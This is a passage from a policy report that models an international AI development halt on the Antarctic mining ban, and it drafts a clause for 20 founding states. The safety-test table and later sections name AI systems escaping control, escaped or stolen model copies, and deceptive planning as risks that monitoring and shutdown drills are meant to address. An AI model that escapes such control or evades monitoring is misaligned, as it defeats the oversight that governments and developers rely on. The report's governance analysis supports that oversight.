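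Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious problem by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's pace, horizons take about a year and a half to grow by a factor of 33, and Naam thinks the horizons for real work are also growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a possible reason. The acceleration it found was in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and it may not extend to other work.

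All these figures measure capability, and a longer horizon is no evidence that a system is safe. During a halt, a longer horizon would suggest that the limit was failing. Capability measures could therefore justify an earlier conference to tighten the limit, but they should not count towards lifting it. The best arrangement is probably a conference every two years, or sooner if a technical body finds that the limit is failing or that safety methods have improved enough to justify a change.

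### The founding group

The Protocol gives special votes to the 26 states that had decision-making rights under the Antarctic Treaty in 1991. An AI halt would need a similar group, because few governments would let later members outvote them on national security. MIRI's draft starts with two states. Finke assumes that China and all 32 NATO members would sign, for a total of 33.

The founding states would have to include the United States and China, which lead the field, though China is about seven months behind the United States by Finke's figures. Countries that supply advanced chips or the machines for making them, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, have a good claim to the next seats, because a halt would rely on their export controls. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but China would almost certainly object to it as a founding state. Negotiators would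 need a provision like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which lets governments cooperate without settling who owns the territory. The World Trade Organization handled the same problem by admitting Taiwan as a customs territory.

A fixed group stops either side from packing the vote with friendly new members. But the list goes out of date, and in AI this could happen quickly. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is a discouraging precedent. It recognises only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. India and Pakistan now have nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. A country that becomes an AI power outside the halt would have just as little reason to join if membership meant accepting limits that other governments controlled.

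Newcomers could earn special votes, as states earn consultative status in Antarctica through research. But if the qualification were computing capacity, a government could gain influence over the halt by building the capacity that the halt restricts. The minerals convention had this flaw, since a state could join the Commission by sponsoring a mine. A better qualification would be a record of compliance, such as five years of inspections without a serious breach.

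Scher and colleagues offer a stronger inducement. Under their draft, only parties could own or operate chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent other countries from developing superintelligence. Outsiders would not be bound by these terms, so the inducement works only while parties control the supply of chips.

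Giving each founder a veto is a separate choice, and it is riskier for AI than for mining. A government might refuse to end a halt just to stop a rival's companies from regaining their lead. The United States and China would probably demand a veto anyway, and negotiators might have to accept that to get them to join.

### The Article 4 tests in AI terms

Under the regime-first condition, members could not lift a halt until they had rules for resumed development, but nobody would have to show that resuming was safe. The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* was stricter. Article 4 set tests that every project had to pass, and Article 8 added a condition on liability. These requirements translate fairly well to AI.

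| The convention's test | A version for AI | Can anyone measure it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate information | Inspectors see the developer's test results and internal safety findings | Partly: they can list what a developer withheld, but not what nobody has studied |
| No significant harm | The system would not escape control or help people to cause mass casualties | Partly for misuse, not for loss of control |
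| Safe technology and procedures | Methods exist that keep a system of this capability acting as people intend | No |
| Monitoring, with the capacity to change the operation | People can follow what the system does and correct it | Partly, for present systems |
| Response to accidents | The developer can shut the system down and deal with escaped or stolen copies | Shutdown yes, in drills; recovering copies no |
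| Cumulative effects | Many licensed systems working at once would not cause harm that one alone would not | No |
| Liability rules in force | Developers pay for damage without proof of fault, backed by insurance or a fund | Yes |

The information test may be harder than it looks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, aiming to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

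Governments deciding whether to end a halt would face the same conflict, because the data that might reassure them could also help someone cheat. They could send inspectors who see everything and publish only their findings. Ministers would then vote on evidence they had not seen, which they might accept more readily if each founding state appointed an inspector.

The requirement for safe methods is the hardest to meet. Finke describes one line of research that tries to explain everything a model produces through a complete list of the concepts it uses internally. Researchers have not agreed on what result would count as passing. Another line seeks mathematical proof that a system cannot produce harmful output, which many developers treat as unachievable. Under Article 4, missing knowledge counted against the project, so an AI halt with the same rule would continue today.

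An accident drill can show how quickly a developer shuts down a model running on its own machines, but not how anyone would recover a copy running on someone else's. Finke also cites a database that counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of which it attributed to malicious actors. Such counts help in judging present safeguards, but they come from systems that a halt would still allow.

The liability test is the easiest to check, because rules and insurance policies either exist or do not. Under the convention, the liability protocol was to set up a fund, paid for by operators or by the whole industry, unless negotiators found another way to cover damage that an operator could not pay for. A similar fund could cover ordinary AI accidents. No fund could compensate the world for losing control of a superintelligence, so passing this test would be weak evidence of safety.

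Critics could fairly say that tests nobody can pass amount to a permanent ban. One answer is to loosen the halt in steps, so that each step produces evidence for the next. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes this approach. It would lift a halt once there is "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause catastrophe. Until then, it would permit more work as understanding improves.

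OpenAI has proposed something similar for AI companies. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's leaders want shared limits that loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

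OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Better training methods would gradually weaken a cap on computation but not a limit on perplexity, because perplexity measures the result of training. However, later training can add abilities that the score does not capture, and perplexity, like a time horizon, measures capability rather than safety.

The detailed tests probably belong in an annex that a technical body can update. OTA explained that the minerals convention's negotiators avoided a detailed mining code because they could not foresee every rule it would need. AI negotiators would know even less about the systems they were regulating.

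### The right to leave

The conditional exit right keeps one or two holdouts from binding everyone else to the mining ban forever. A state that left the Protocol to mine might pollute a stretch of coast. The same right could do far more damage in an AI halt, because a departing state might build the system that the halt existed to prevent, and every other country would share the risk. Its rivals would also have a reason to leave at once, so the first departure could end the halt within weeks.

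The right to withdraw would also help only governments that want to resume development, which could use it or threaten to. A government that thinks a new limit is dangerously loose would gain nothing by leaving, because that would not stop other countries from building what it objects to.

Still, some governments may not sign an agreement they cannot leave, as the United States showed in 1991. Finke adds that a state with too little freedom inside an agreement is more likely to break it. But exit clauses in arms treaties have not always kept departures orderly. North Korea gave notice under the non-proliferation treaty in 1993, took it back, and left in 2003, and many members still do not accept that it has left. The United States used a similar clause to quit the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, notice from one signatory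 could end the treaty for all of them after about 14 years, and Japan eventually gave that notice.

The better course is to keep the condition in Article 25(5)(b) but change its consequence. If a large majority has adopted a new limit and a few states will not ratify it, the majority should be able to move together to the new limit and its licensing rules. The holdouts could then no longer block the majority, and every state would still be regulated. A state that wants to withdraw on its own would gain nothing, which some governments will see as a drawback.

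### The research exemption

Article 7 prohibits prospecting but exempts scientific research, even when the two look identical, and Russia has relied on that exemption for its seismic surveys. In AI, safety research and capabilities research overlap at least as much. A researcher who studies how a model makes plans may learn how to detect when it plans to deceive people, and may also learn how to make it plan better. One experiment could produce both discoveries, and the researcher might not know beforehand which to expect.

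The minerals convention distinguished prospecting from science by aim, which an inspector cannot see, but distinguished prospecting from exploration partly by drilling depth, which an inspector can measure. An AI halt could reduce the problem by also using a measurable limit, allowing any experiment that uses less than a set amount of computation, whatever its purpose, and prohibiting anything larger.

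This would miss some of the most important research, because people can discover better training methods in small experiments. MIRI's draft restricts such research directly, which again raises the problem of judging an experiment's purpose.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of exempting one highly secure, closely monitored project, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, for safety studies that need a system above the limit. Several governments could staff it and watch one another's work. Finke warns that a global project might become more powerful than any one member state. If the halt could end only after a particular state joined the project, that state could prolong the halt by staying out.

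Antarctic scientists can show good faith by publishing their data, but an AI researcher who does the same may show others how to build the systems the halt bans. *AI 2040* nevertheless proposes making all AI research public so that dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. This seems wise only if members can reliably stop large training runs, because published methods are much less useful to a cheat without computing power.

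### Differences between mines and data centres

Demand is the most important difference. Members of the mining ban have so far given up little, whereas the leading members of an AI halt would give up something valuable immediately. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* refers to commercial competition and to countries' growing stake in having the most capable systems. According to Constantin, OpenAI says its own pause in September set it back against competitors. A halt that covered every company would reduce this disadvantage, but its members would still lose revenue and military advantage.

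AI development is also already under way. The Antarctic governments only had to keep things as they were, but an AI halt would require stopping work in progress and deciding what to do with existing systems. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Existing systems could therefore keep improving training methods during a halt.

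A ban on superintelligence alone would be closer to the mining ban, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for preventing a dangerous new technology. But companies are approaching superintelligence by improving products they already sell, so a ban that covered only superintelligence might take effect too late.

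An AI halt would also be harder to verify than the mining ban. An oil rig off Antarctica would need ships, a port and months of work in the open. Under Article 14 of the Protocol, inspectors can examine stations, ships and the records kept on them, and their reports become public. Inspectors could also find a large data centre, but they could not tell from the building whether its chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above agreed thresholds, but concedes that the button depends on technical safeguards maturing in time. Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that states could not stop one another's development, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

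Finally, unnecessary delay would do more harm in an AI halt than in the mining ban. The oil will still be there if the ban lasts ten years too long, but if a halt delays a medical treatment by ten years, people who die waiting will never benefit from it. This is a good argument against the fifty-year clock and letting one state block the end of a halt. It is a weaker argument for easier safety tests, because losing control of an advanced system could also be irreversible and could harm far more people.

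### A clause for 20 founding states

The following clause was written for this report, and no government or organisation has proposed it. It assumes 20 founding states, any number of other members, and a Technical Panel of experts.

1. The limit on training AI systems stays in force until members change it under this article.
2. Members hold a review conference every two years. They also meet within 60 days if the Panel reports that developers can pass the safety tests in the annex, or that the limit is failing.
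3. A conference may raise the limit only if the Panel has confirmed a pass on every safety test and a licensing regime, with inspectors and liability rules, is ready to operate. Adoption requires a majority of all members, including 15 founding states.
4. The new limit applies to every member once 18 founding states have ratified it.
5. From 12 months after adoption, the new limit applies among the states that have ratified it, if they include at least 15 founding states. The others stay under the old limit. Members have no other right to leave the halt.
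6. After a serious accident, any six founding states may restore the previous limit for 90 days. An extension requires 11 founding states.
7. Changing this article, or weakening a safety test, requires 18 founding states.

Fifteen of the 20 founding states is the same three-quarters share that a mining amendment needs from the original 26. Six founding states can therefore block a new limit. Three to five can delay it for a year and stay out of it themselves, and one or two cannot stop it. Paragraph 6 reverses the arrangement in the minerals convention, where stopping a harmful mine took seven votes out of ten, because stopping AI development should be easier than starting it.

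### The tests are met but two states refuse

Suppose the Panel confirms a pass on every test, the licensing regime is ready, and 18 of the 20 founding states vote for a higher limit and ratify it, while the other two refuse. The new limit takes effect for every member when the eighteenth state ratifies it. Under the Antarctic rules, either of the two could have stopped it from taking effect, and after five years other members could have been free of the halt with no AI rules in its place.

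The two states can keep a stricter limit at home, but that will not protect them from systems other countries build. If they think the Panel was wrong, they can restore the old limit only with four allies and after a serious accident. This is hard on them, particularly if they turn out to be right. But requiring their consent would let any single government prolong the halt, for any reason, after the evidence supported ending it.

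The result also depends on which countries the two are. If they were the United States and China, the other 18 would have a legal right to train larger systems but might not have the chips. Those 18 would probably have to negotiate with the two even though they won the vote.

### The tests are not met but most states want to resume

Suppose that 16 of the 20 founding states want to resume, although the Panel has found that no developer can pass the test for safe methods. Under paragraph 3, the conference could not adopt a higher limit. The Antarctic procedure would be weaker, because 16 of 20 is more than three-quarters and those states, with a majority of all members, could adopt an amendment containing a licensing regime, however unsafe the technology. Their opponents could refuse to ratify it, but after three years any member could give notice to leave.

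The 16 could try to weaken the safety test instead, but paragraph 7 requires 18 votes for that. Pressuring the Panel would be more likely to work. If governments appoint its members, a determined majority could gradually replace cautious experts with agreeable ones, and the clause as written would not stop them. Long fixed terms would make this harder, and so would letting each founding state appoint one expert and requiring 15 of the 20 to agree that a developer had passed.

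No wording could stop 16 governments from breaking the agreement together, and they might well do so if a country outside the halt were close to building superintelligence. Finke's plan would let members withdraw on four months' notice in that situation, whereas this clause only lets them meet and agree on a response. An exception for outside threats would be more realistic, but almost any government could justify using it by pointing to a foreign data centre. Leaving it out is reasonable if the members control most of the world's advanced chips, but hard to defend otherwise.

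### Everyone agrees but ratification is slow

In the last case, the Panel confirms a pass on every test and all 20 founding states vote for the new limit, but their legislatures are slow to ratify it. At the pace of the Protocol's own ratifications, the fifteenth founding state would ratify three to five years after the vote. Paragraph 5 was meant to help after 12 months, but it would have no effect until then.

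People would lose the benefits of AI for years even though no government objected. The Panel's findings could also go out of date, because researchers might discover training methods that its tests had not covered. And a government that had voted for the new limit might see little harm in letting its companies start early, which would encourage other governments to ignore the rules.

One fix is to adapt the rule in the Protocol's technical annexes, where a change normally takes effect unless somebody objects. Under paragraph 4, a new AI limit could take effect six months after adoption unless three founding states object. Two objections would still not be enough to stop it, and a slow legislature could no longer delay it by accident.

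The mining ban is not in an annex, so a government's silence can never count towards lifting it. Counting silence as consent is less dangerous under this clause, because 15 founding states must already have voted in favour and the Panel must have confirmed that developers can pass the tests. But legislatures would lose their separate vote on each new limit. They would have to accept this loss when they ratified the halt itself, and some, for example the US Senate, might refuse.
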